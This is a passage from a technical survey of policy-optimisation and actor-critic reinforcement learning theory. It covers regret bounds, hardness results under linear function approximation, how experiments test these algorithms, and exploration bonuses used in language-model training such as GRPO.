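Cai and colleagues note that their proof also covers a start state drawn from a fixed distribution, because the comparator's average occupancy is still the same in every episode. A start state that follows a schedule can break the guarantee. Suppose that episodes have one step and start at u in odd-numbered episodes and at v in even-numbered ones. At u, only action a gives reward 1 in odd episodes, and only action b does in even ones. All rewards at v are 0. With full information, the actor updates its policy at u after every episode. The two actions have equal total rewards before each odd episode, so the policy at u is then uniform for any η. In each odd episode, the learner's expected reward is therefore 1/2 lower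 than that of the comparator that always plays a, which gives a regret of K/4 over K episodes.

Value-based methods for fixed rewards do not need this step of the proof. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyses one such method, which allows a different start state in every episode.

Stopping early can also make a guarantee uninformative. With H = 10, A = 4 and a step size tuned for 10,000 episodes, the bound on the actor term after 100 episodes is 84 per episode, although regret cannot exceed 10 per episode.

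The random output matters especially for algorithms that reset the actor to uniform, such as feature contraction and the NORA algorithm of Tan and colleagues. If the run ends just after a reset, the last policy is the uniform one, which opens the twenty-press lock about once in a million episodes.

### Which functions have to be linear

Papers on linear function approximation make assumptions of very different strength. A weak one requires only that the optimal action values Q⋆ be linear in the features, so that d numbers at each step describe the best policy. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) shows that finding a good policy under this assumption can take exponentially many samples, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

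That construction relies on tiny differences between the best action and the rest. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove that a learner without a simulator can still need exponentially many samples when the gap is constant. In their problem, one of m actions, a⋆, is the right one, but the learner doesn't know which. Each action has a unit vector v(a), and the vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another. After any action other than a⋆, the episode continues with probability at most 1/2, and neither the reward nor the next state depends on a⋆. The learner can therefore learn about a⋆ only by trying it or by reaching the last step, which has probability at most 2^-(H−1). Yet Q⋆ is exactly linear, with weights (1, v(a⋆)). With a simulator, the learner could jump to the last step and compute these weights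 from about d rewards.

An elliptical bonus does not help when only Q⋆ is assumed to be linear. The proof that justifies the bonus needs the Bellman backup of the current critic (the reward plus the expected next value) to be linear, and linearity of Q⋆ guarantees this only for the backup of Q⋆ itself.

Hardness results need the same numerical check as regret bounds. This construction uses e^(d/288) nearly perpendicular vectors, rounded down. That is about 35 million at d = 5,000 but only 1 at d = 10, so the construction doesn't show that a problem that small is hard.

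Planning can be hard even without a huge action set. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves a lower bound exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), using only about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions. The bound holds even with a simulator and deterministic transitions. For a fixed number of actions A, the paper also gives a planner whose number of simulator calls is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A, provided that the optimal state values V⋆ are linear, or that Q⋆ is linear and transitions are deterministic. With d = H = 10 and ε = 1, (dH/ε)^A is 10,000 for two actions and 10^20 for ten. Splitting one choice among A actions into log₂ A binary choices does not generally avoid this growth, because the new choices need features of their own.

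Weisz and colleagues also show that if V⋆ and Q⋆ are both linear in every state and the learner has all the features in advance, polynomially many samples are enough for any number of actions. If V⋆ and Q⋆ are linear only in the states that the learner can reach, the exponential lower bound applies. Known features that work in every state can therefore contain information about which states are reachable, and in robotics, for example, that set can have a complicated shape.

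A stronger assumption is that the action values of every policy are linear. Weisz (2023) proves in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* that such a problem is a linear MDP apart from some states where the choice of action hardly matters under any policy. An algorithm can learn to skip those states and find an ε-optimal policy from polynomially many samples, but it is not computationally efficient. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) addresses the computational problem for deterministic transitions and reports that no known algorithm is efficient in both samples and computation for the general case.

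An actor-critic method with softmax policies evaluates only softmax policies, but assuming that the values of those policies are linear does not guarantee efficient computation. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves that when values are linear only for a given class of greedy policies, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. A similar result holds for softmax policies. An explicit actor such as that of Lin and colleagues needs the further assumption that the policy features can fit the critic's values.

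Linear Bellman completeness is the assumption that the Bellman backup of every linear function is linear. It is the natural condition for fitting a critic one step at a time, but it does not cover a critic with a bonus. As *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains, the usual bonuses are not linear in the features, so their backups need not be linear either. In a linear MDP, every function, including clipped values and bonuses, has a linear backup, so the proofs in the earlier sections can add a bonus at one step and still use linear regression at the step before.

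Adding features can break completeness, although it cannot break realisability. If rewards are constant and the only feature is a constant, every backup is constant, so the class is complete. Adding a feature at step 2 that is 1 in half the states and 0 in the rest can break this, because its backup contains the probability of landing in that half, which may not be linear in the features at step 1.

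| What is linear in the features | Samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Only Q⋆ | Exponential in the worst case | Also exponential, since the learner has to collect the samples |
| Q^π for every policy π | Polynomial | No efficient method known in general |
| The backup of every linear function | Polynomial | Efficient methods for special cases, such as deterministic transitions or few actions |
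| The backup of every function (linear MDP) | Polynomial | Efficient |

For general critics, the strength of the closure assumption depends on what the critic estimates. NORA estimates the optimal values, so the auxiliary class in Tan and colleagues' theorem has to contain only one backup of each critic. If the critic instead estimates the current policy's values, the class has to contain every chain of backups under the policies that the actor might play, which usually makes it far larger.

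### Plain policy gradient is not covered

A bound for the exponentiated-gradient update does not apply to code that trains the same softmax policy by ordinary gradient ascent. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct discounted problems with at most three actions per state on which plain gradient ascent needs at least

(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) iterations

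to bring the average gap below 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The learner has exact gradients, starts from the uniform policy and begins episodes from a uniform distribution over states, so neither noise nor poor coverage causes the delay.

Convergence can be slow because the gradient contains the factor π(a | s). An action can look bad until the policy has improved in the states it leads to, and by then its probability may be tiny, which makes its gradient tiny too. In the chain that Li and colleagues build, the number of iterations a state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places closer to the end. If one state takes 1,000 iterations, the state twenty places further from the end takes at least about 10^173.

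Natural policy gradient cancels this factor. Its iteration bound is of order 1/((1−γ)²ε), regardless of the number of states. Ignoring constants, this is about 16,000 iterations for γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.07.

### How close the rates are to the best possible

For fixed rewards, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(SAH³K) on some tabular problem and d√(H³K) on some linear MDP. The count bonus of Efroni and colleagues gives a rate that is √(SH) times the tabular limit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee*, reduce the regret to order

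√(SAH³K) + √(AH⁴K) + S^(5/2) A^(5/4) H^(3/2) K^(1/4).

For large K and S > H, this matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

Value-based methods avoid the extra √S in the count bonus by splitting the transition error into its effect on V⋆, which does not depend on the data, and its effect on the difference between V̂ and V⋆. Optimism controls the second effect because it keeps V̂ at or above V⋆. With a cautious actor, however, the critic is guaranteed only to be at or above the value of the current policy.

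Wu and colleagues therefore give each state a reference value, which is the average of the critic's estimates on past visits. They prove that this value comes within order √(H/S) of V⋆. The bonus then depends on the variance of the reference values and on how far the current estimates are from them.

Wu and colleagues replace the KL penalty of the exponentiated-gradient update with the squared distance between the old and new action probabilities, and decrease the step size over time. With decreasing steps, the telescoping argument leaves the largest divergence divided by the final step size. This term is bounded because the squared distance is at most 2, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. The actor's update therefore no longer requires K, although the bonus still does. However, the actor's part of the bound grows with √A instead of √(log A).

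The K^(1/4) term falls below the leading term only when K exceeds S⁸A³, which is 1.6 trillion episodes for S = 20 and A = 4. With H = 10, the whole bound becomes smaller than Efroni and colleagues' bound after about 70 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Value-based methods still have better regret bounds than policy optimisation in linear MDPs. The value-based method of He et al. matches the lower bound of d√(H³K) for large K, up to logarithms. The best policy optimisation method in Tan et al.'s comparison for linear MDPs is feature contraction. For d = H = 10 and A = 4, the leading terms give an average loss per episode of 1 after 100,000 episodes for He et al.'s method and after about 11 million for feature contraction.

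He et al. remove a factor of √H from the regret bound of an earlier value-based method by giving noisier observations less weight in the regression. They remove a factor of √d by estimating the variance of V⋆ instead of covering all possible value estimates. This second step relies on optimism about V⋆ and on value estimates that never increase. Their result covers only fixed rewards, whereas feature contraction also handles adversarial rewards with full information.

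### What replaces a fixed horizon

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, extend policy optimisation to discounted linear MDPs, where no step is the last. After each step, the process continues with probability γ and otherwise restarts from a fixed distribution. An episode therefore lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Writing H for this effective horizon, the regret is of order

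√(d³H³K) + √(dH^(9/2)K log A),

for fixed rewards or adversarial ones with full information. With γ = 0.9, d = 10 and A = 4, a randomly drawn past policy has an expected loss of 1 after about 1.4 million episodes, or 14 million steps. This is less than the 11 million episodes for feature contraction, but the problems differ. Here the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner does not have to estimate a separate set for each one.

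Without a last step, the learner cannot compute the critic backwards from zero. Instead, it applies one Bellman update to its previous estimate in each episode. That estimate was made for an earlier policy, so the proof only works if the policy changes slowly, which the KL penalty ensures.

Repeated updates could also make the bonuses accumulate without limit. To prevent this, Moulin and colleagues compute values as if each poorly known action might lead to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. This method resembles feature contraction and, like it, lets the learner store a policy as d weights and one matrix.

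The restarts replace the fixed horizon. In the twenty-press lock without restarts, the first wrong press would leave the learner in the dead state for good. Moulin and colleagues point out that their objective, the discounted reward from a fixed start distribution, requires restarts unless the transitions satisfy strong assumptions. A user therefore has to check that the real system can restart at random times.

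Some systems, such as network routers, run without restarts and aim for the highest average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the best long-run average is the same from every start state and that a bound is known on the span, the largest difference in total reward that the start state can make under optimal play. If early mistakes could trap the learner in a bad region, its regret could grow linearly.

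The value-based method has regret of order span × √(d³T) over T steps. It approximates the average reward by a discounted problem with γ close to 1. In the tabular version, γ = 1 − 1/√T, so for a million steps the discounted values can reach 1,000. The known span limits how much the estimates can differ between states, so the bonus does not have to grow with the discounted values. The linear version's computation still grows with the number of states.

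Hong and colleagues also list an earlier method, MDP-EXP2, which uses exponential weights and has regret of order d√(τ³T), where τ is a mixing time. It requires that, under every policy, the starting state has little effect on the distribution of states after about τ steps. This assumption can fail in very easy problems. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step, a bad state gives 0, and the learner can stay or switch at every step. Under a policy that always stays, the learner never leaves its starting state, so the theorem for MDP-EXP2 does not apply, even though the span is only 1.

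## Testing an implementation against the theory

A regret bound applies to one exact algorithm, and working code nearly always differs from it. Experiments can show whether the code still explores, but most do not measure the quantities that the proofs bound.

### Two locks, and remembering to try both

Agarwal and colleagues tested PC-PG, which saves a cover of past policies, on a harder version of the combination lock. The first action leads into one of two locks. Each lock takes H correct presses to open, and at each press nine of the ten buttons lead to a dead state. Opening one lock gives a reward of 5 and opening the other gives 2, but every correct press subtracts 1/H. The best return is therefore 4, while opening the other lock returns 1 and failing immediately returns 0.

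The baselines were PPO alone and PPO with random network distillation (RND), a common bonus for neural networks. RND trains one network to predict the output of a fixed random network and adds a bonus where the prediction is poor, usually in unfamiliar states. The table gives the success rate over 20 random seeds.

| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
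| PPO with RND | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| PC-PG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With RND, the learner often reached the end of one lock, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and it never went back to explore the other. PC-PG could still reach both locks through its saved policies. Agarwal and colleagues tried six bonus scales between 0.5 and 10,000 for the baseline, so it was not badly tuned. With 20 runs the standard error is about 0.11, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.55 could be chance. Twenty successes in 20 runs rule out success rates below 86 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

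The experiment tests whether a policy cover prevents forgetting. It does not test the sample complexity, because it measures the success rate rather than the number of episodes required. The linear MDP theorem does not cover the experiment either, because the features in the bonus describe only the state, and in a linear MDP with such features every action would have the same effect.

The other two tests used five seeds each. In a 20 × 20 maze with no reward, PC-PG visited a much larger share of the locations in 10 million steps than PPO with RND did, while plain PPO's share hardly grew. In MountainCar, a car receives a reward of 100 for reaching a hilltop and a small penalty for using its engine. Plain PPO learned to do nothing, and PPO with RND solved the task with some seeds. PC-PG found a good policy with all five, though this is still consistent with a true success rate of 55 per cent.

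### Tetris, Deep Sea and Atari

Tan and colleagues tested the growth rate of regret by plotting cumulative regret, averaged over 30 trials, on a Tetris task built as a linear MDP. They compared three algorithms: NORA, which rarely updates its critic; a simpler variant that updates its critic in every episode; and LSVI-UCB, a value-based method with elliptical bonuses. The simpler variant had the lowest regret. NORA's regret was slightly higher than LSVI-UCB's, but it also grew roughly as √K.

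The result provides little evidence about general critics because the code uses elliptical bonuses instead of NORA's search. The code also doesn't clip the critic, which Tan and colleagues say satisfies the simpler variant's condition on the policy class, but bonuses computed from different matrices still violate that condition. Unclipped values can also fall outside the range assumed in the actor's one-step inequality.

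The comparison with Cal-QL used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The code for the two versions differed only in whether it took the best of ten sampled actions. The version that did so performed better, so the result is evidence that mild optimism helps even when stored data are available.

Lin and colleagues tested their explicit log-linear policy on two small problems, using 600 episodes of 100 steps each and 20 seeds. One was a random MDP with 15 states and 5 actions. The other was Deep Sea, a 10 × 10 grid where the learner has to move right at every step to earn a reward of 1, and each move right carries a small penalty. They compared the explicit policy with a version that stores every past critic and with a value-based method that uses the same Langevin noise.

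In the random MDP, the explicit policy caught up with the stored critics within about 100 episodes, while the value-based method levelled off at a much lower return. In Deep Sea, all three did about equally well. The projection error, which enters the regret bound as Kε_proj, therefore did little harm in these problems. In a 15 × 15 Deep Sea, removing the noise lowered average returns at the smaller feature dimensions tested, which is direct evidence that the noise helps exploration.

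These runs are too short to test the regret bound. For the random MDP, the bound on the actor term is about 440,000 even at the best step size, while the regret over 600 episodes of 100 steps cannot exceed 60,000. The best step size is about 0.0007, but the smallest that Lin and colleagues tried was 0.1. They also used one noisy critic instead of about d critics, and reported the best setting from a search. A regret bound for the whole procedure would also have to include the reward lost in the search's other runs.

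On Atari games, a neural-network version ran for 10 million steps with five seeds per game. It matched or beat PPO, and did the same against DQN in most of the games. The Langevin noise used for exploration was probably too small to matter much. Such noise normally has standard deviation √(2 × step size/β), where β is the inverse temperature. With the listed step size of 0.0003 and the smallest β tried, 10^12, the noise would change each weight by only about 0.00000002 per update. The Atari result is therefore better evidence for the actor's regression objective than for the exploration method.

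### Where working code leaves the proof

| Change in the code | Step of the proof that fails |
|---|---|
| PPO's clipped objective | The one-step inequality, because no single η describes the update and the divergences need not telescope |
| Neural-network actor | The separate bound in every state, because an update for one state changes the policy in others |
| Neural-network critic | The guarantee that the bonus covers the regression error everywhere |
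| Bonus added to recorded rewards | Optimism for actions the learner has not tried |
| Bonus scale tuned down | The upper half of the two-sided condition, so Bellman errors can be positive |
| One noisy critic instead of about d | The high probability that the largest estimate is optimistic everywhere |
| Unclipped critic | The range of payoffs in the one-step inequality |
| Last policy returned | The conversion from regret to an ε-optimal policy |

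Adding the bonus to the reward is equivalent to adding it to the critic in a tabular backward computation over all actions, but not necessarily when the critic is trained on recorded data. If the learner has never taken an action in some state, the data don't include the bonus for that action there, and a new network may value it near zero. The analysed version of PC-PG avoids this by adding the bonus to the fitted value of every action. The code of Agarwal and colleagues instead trains PPO on the reward plus the bonus, and takes a random first action in 5 per cent of rollouts.

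Their code has two more changes. It uses φᵀΛ⁻¹φ itself as the bonus instead of switching on a large bonus at a threshold. It also weights the saved policies to maximise the log-determinant of their combined feature covariance, which favours broad coverage. (The pseudocode in their appendix has a minimum here, which would favour narrow coverage, so anyone who reimplements the method should follow the main text.)

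Tuning the constants is hard to avoid. Lin and colleagues also analyse their actor with an elliptical bonus, whose proven scale is 3CH√d, where they give the factor C explicitly. With d = H = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, C is at least 38 even without the part that covers the policy class. The scale is then about 3,660. After 10,000 visits to the same unit-length feature vector, the bonus is still about 37, so the critic stays at its cap of at most 10 for the whole run. The theorem does not cover any scale that lets the learner improve within 10,000 episodes.

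Some replacements are safe. Lin and colleagues prove that the actor can multiply each probability by 1 + η × advantage instead of by an exponential, though the bound is then about twice as large. Tan and colleagues allow any actor update that has low regret against both the best policy and the critic's greedy policy.

### A test on a lock with a known optimum

The two-button lock is a good first test because the tester can calculate everything exactly. Let p_h be the probability that the policy presses the right button at press h in the live state. The policy's value is p_1 × p_2 × … × p_H, so the regret of an episode is one minus this product. In each episode, the code should log three numbers:

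- the actor term, Σ_h [Q̂_h(live, right) − V̂_h(live)];
- the comparator's Bellman error, Σ_h ξ_h(live, right);
- minus the learner's Bellman error, −Σ_h Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) ξ_h(s, a), where q_h is the learner's occupancy.

The test computes ξ from the true transitions, which the learner does not know. The three numbers must add up to the episode's regret for any critic, so the first check uses a critic filled with random numbers. If the total is wrong, the fault is in the indexing or the logging, and there is no point in training until it is fixed.

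The split also distinguishes failures that look the same on a reward curve. A uniform policy on the three-press lock has a regret of 0.875 regardless of the critic.

| Critic | Actor term | Comparator's Bellman error | Minus learner's Bellman error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
| At the cap everywhere (3, 2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2.875 | 0.875 |
| Exact | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

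A learner with the zero critic does not improve its policy until it opens the lock by chance. With the critic at its cap, it starts to improve once the bonuses shrink. With the exact critic, it improves at the next update.

The next test checks exploration by recording how many episodes pass before the first opening on locks of length 5, 10 and 15. If adding five presses to the lock multiplies that number by about 32, as it does for a uniform policy, the bonus is not working.

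To test the rate, the tester can run the learner separately with K = 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, set η for each K, and plot the final regret against √K. If regret grows as √K, the points lie on a straight line and regret doubles from one run to the next, whereas linear regret would quadruple. A single long run with a fixed η can't replace these runs, because one term in the actor's bound, ηH³K/2, grows linearly in K when η is fixed. The lock should be short enough for the learner to open it early in the shortest run. Regret may then level off, which is consistent with the theorem because √K is an upper bound that covers the hardest problems.

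The number of seeds should depend on the failure rate being claimed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method fails in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, a tester needs 59 successful runs in a row. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent, the tester needs 299.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy becomes nearly deterministic early, and seeds settle at different rewards | Bonus too small, or missing for untried actions; η too large | Whether the comparator's Bellman error is positive |
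| The policy stays uniform | Bonus scale too large | Whether most of the critic's values equal the cap |
| Bonuses never shrink | The code resets its counts or matrix, or counts equivalent actions separately | The bonus at one fixed state and action after 1, 10 and 100 visits |
| The critic is below its Bellman target | Out-of-date critic, wrong sign on the bonus, or a cap that is too low | ξ at every state and action, just before the actor update |
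| The three terms do not add up to the regret | Comparator's and learner's states swapped, or a critic target that uses the best action | The random critic |
| Regret jumps at regular intervals | Actor resets | The times of the resets |
| Regret grows linearly after the first opening | Persistent critic error, or η fixed for a shorter run | Which of the three terms keeps growing |

Counting equivalent actions separately is an easy mistake with text, where many wordings have the same meaning. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that this mistake raises regret in a bandit model of tree search. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the count, and one answer has 50 wordings. Bringing the bonus down to 0.1 for all of them takes 5,000 samples with separate counts, but 100 with a shared count.

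### Bonuses in language-model training

When developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, the prompt is usually the state and the whole response is the action, so an episode has one step. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), estimates advantages without a critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This training tends to make responses less varied. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

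*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds an elliptical bonus to the GRPO reward. The feature vector h of a response is the average of the model's last-layer activations over the response's tokens, projected to 512 dimensions. The bonus is proportional to hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of hhᵀ over the current group. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 samples as the same model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. Across three test sets, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@256.

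No regret bound from the earlier sections covers this method, because its bonus does not shrink as data accumulate. The elliptical potential lemma requires a matrix that keeps growing, but Σ contains only the current group from each training step. For eight responses with unit-length features and an identity matrix as the starting Σ, the bonuses add up to 0.89 if the features are identical and to 4 if they are orthogonal, at every training step. The bonus rewards variety within a group. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same kind of bonus, also computed within a group, for tasks without checkable answers.

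In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count final answers instead of whole responses throughout training. This is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. An answer that has come up N times for a question gets a bonus of 1/√N. The bonus consistently helped the models solve more training questions, but it improved test results significantly in only one setting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the easier training set.

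The usual reason for a 1/√N bonus is weak here because the checker is deterministic, so one sample is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Yet the first 100 samples of a wrong answer still earn bonuses that sum to 18.6 before scaling. Song and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes negative after four visits. This version and one that penalises repeated answers within a group beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32, averaged over several maths tests and three seeds. However, a negative bonus lacks the optimism that the regret proofs need, and Song and colleagues' theory covers a simplified bandit problem, not the GRPO training runs.

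Regret depends on average reward, so a higher pass@k does not imply lower regret. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem with probability 0.02. The second model has a higher pass@256 (0.99 compared with 0.50) but a lower average reward (0.02 compared with 0.50), and therefore higher regret.

Other papers use parts of the theory. *CDE* (2025) proves that its critic-based bonus is equivalent to a count bonus in a linear MDP, but this equivalence alone does not give a regret bound for training a language model. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards longer reasoning and cites the logarithmic regret of a count-based bandit algorithm, but that theorem does not cover the length reward.

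Two papers study learning from human preferences. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its elliptical bonus on past comparisons, and its confidence guarantee assumes that the difference in reward between two responses is linear in the model's features. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares its bonus with three earlier ones over three rounds of training, which is too few to show how regret grows.

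*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives the closest guarantee, for one-step problems with a KL penalty towards a reference policy π_ref. In each round, the learner fits a reward estimate R̂ by least squares, adds a bonus b for uncertainty, and samples from a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(η(R̂ + b)). Its regret after K rounds is of order √(dK log N) up to logarithms, where d measures how hard the class of reward functions is to explore and N is the class's covering number. The guarantee requires computing the bonus over the whole class and sampling exactly from the resulting policy. GRPO does neither. It instead updates the model's weights by gradient steps on a clipped or penalised objective.
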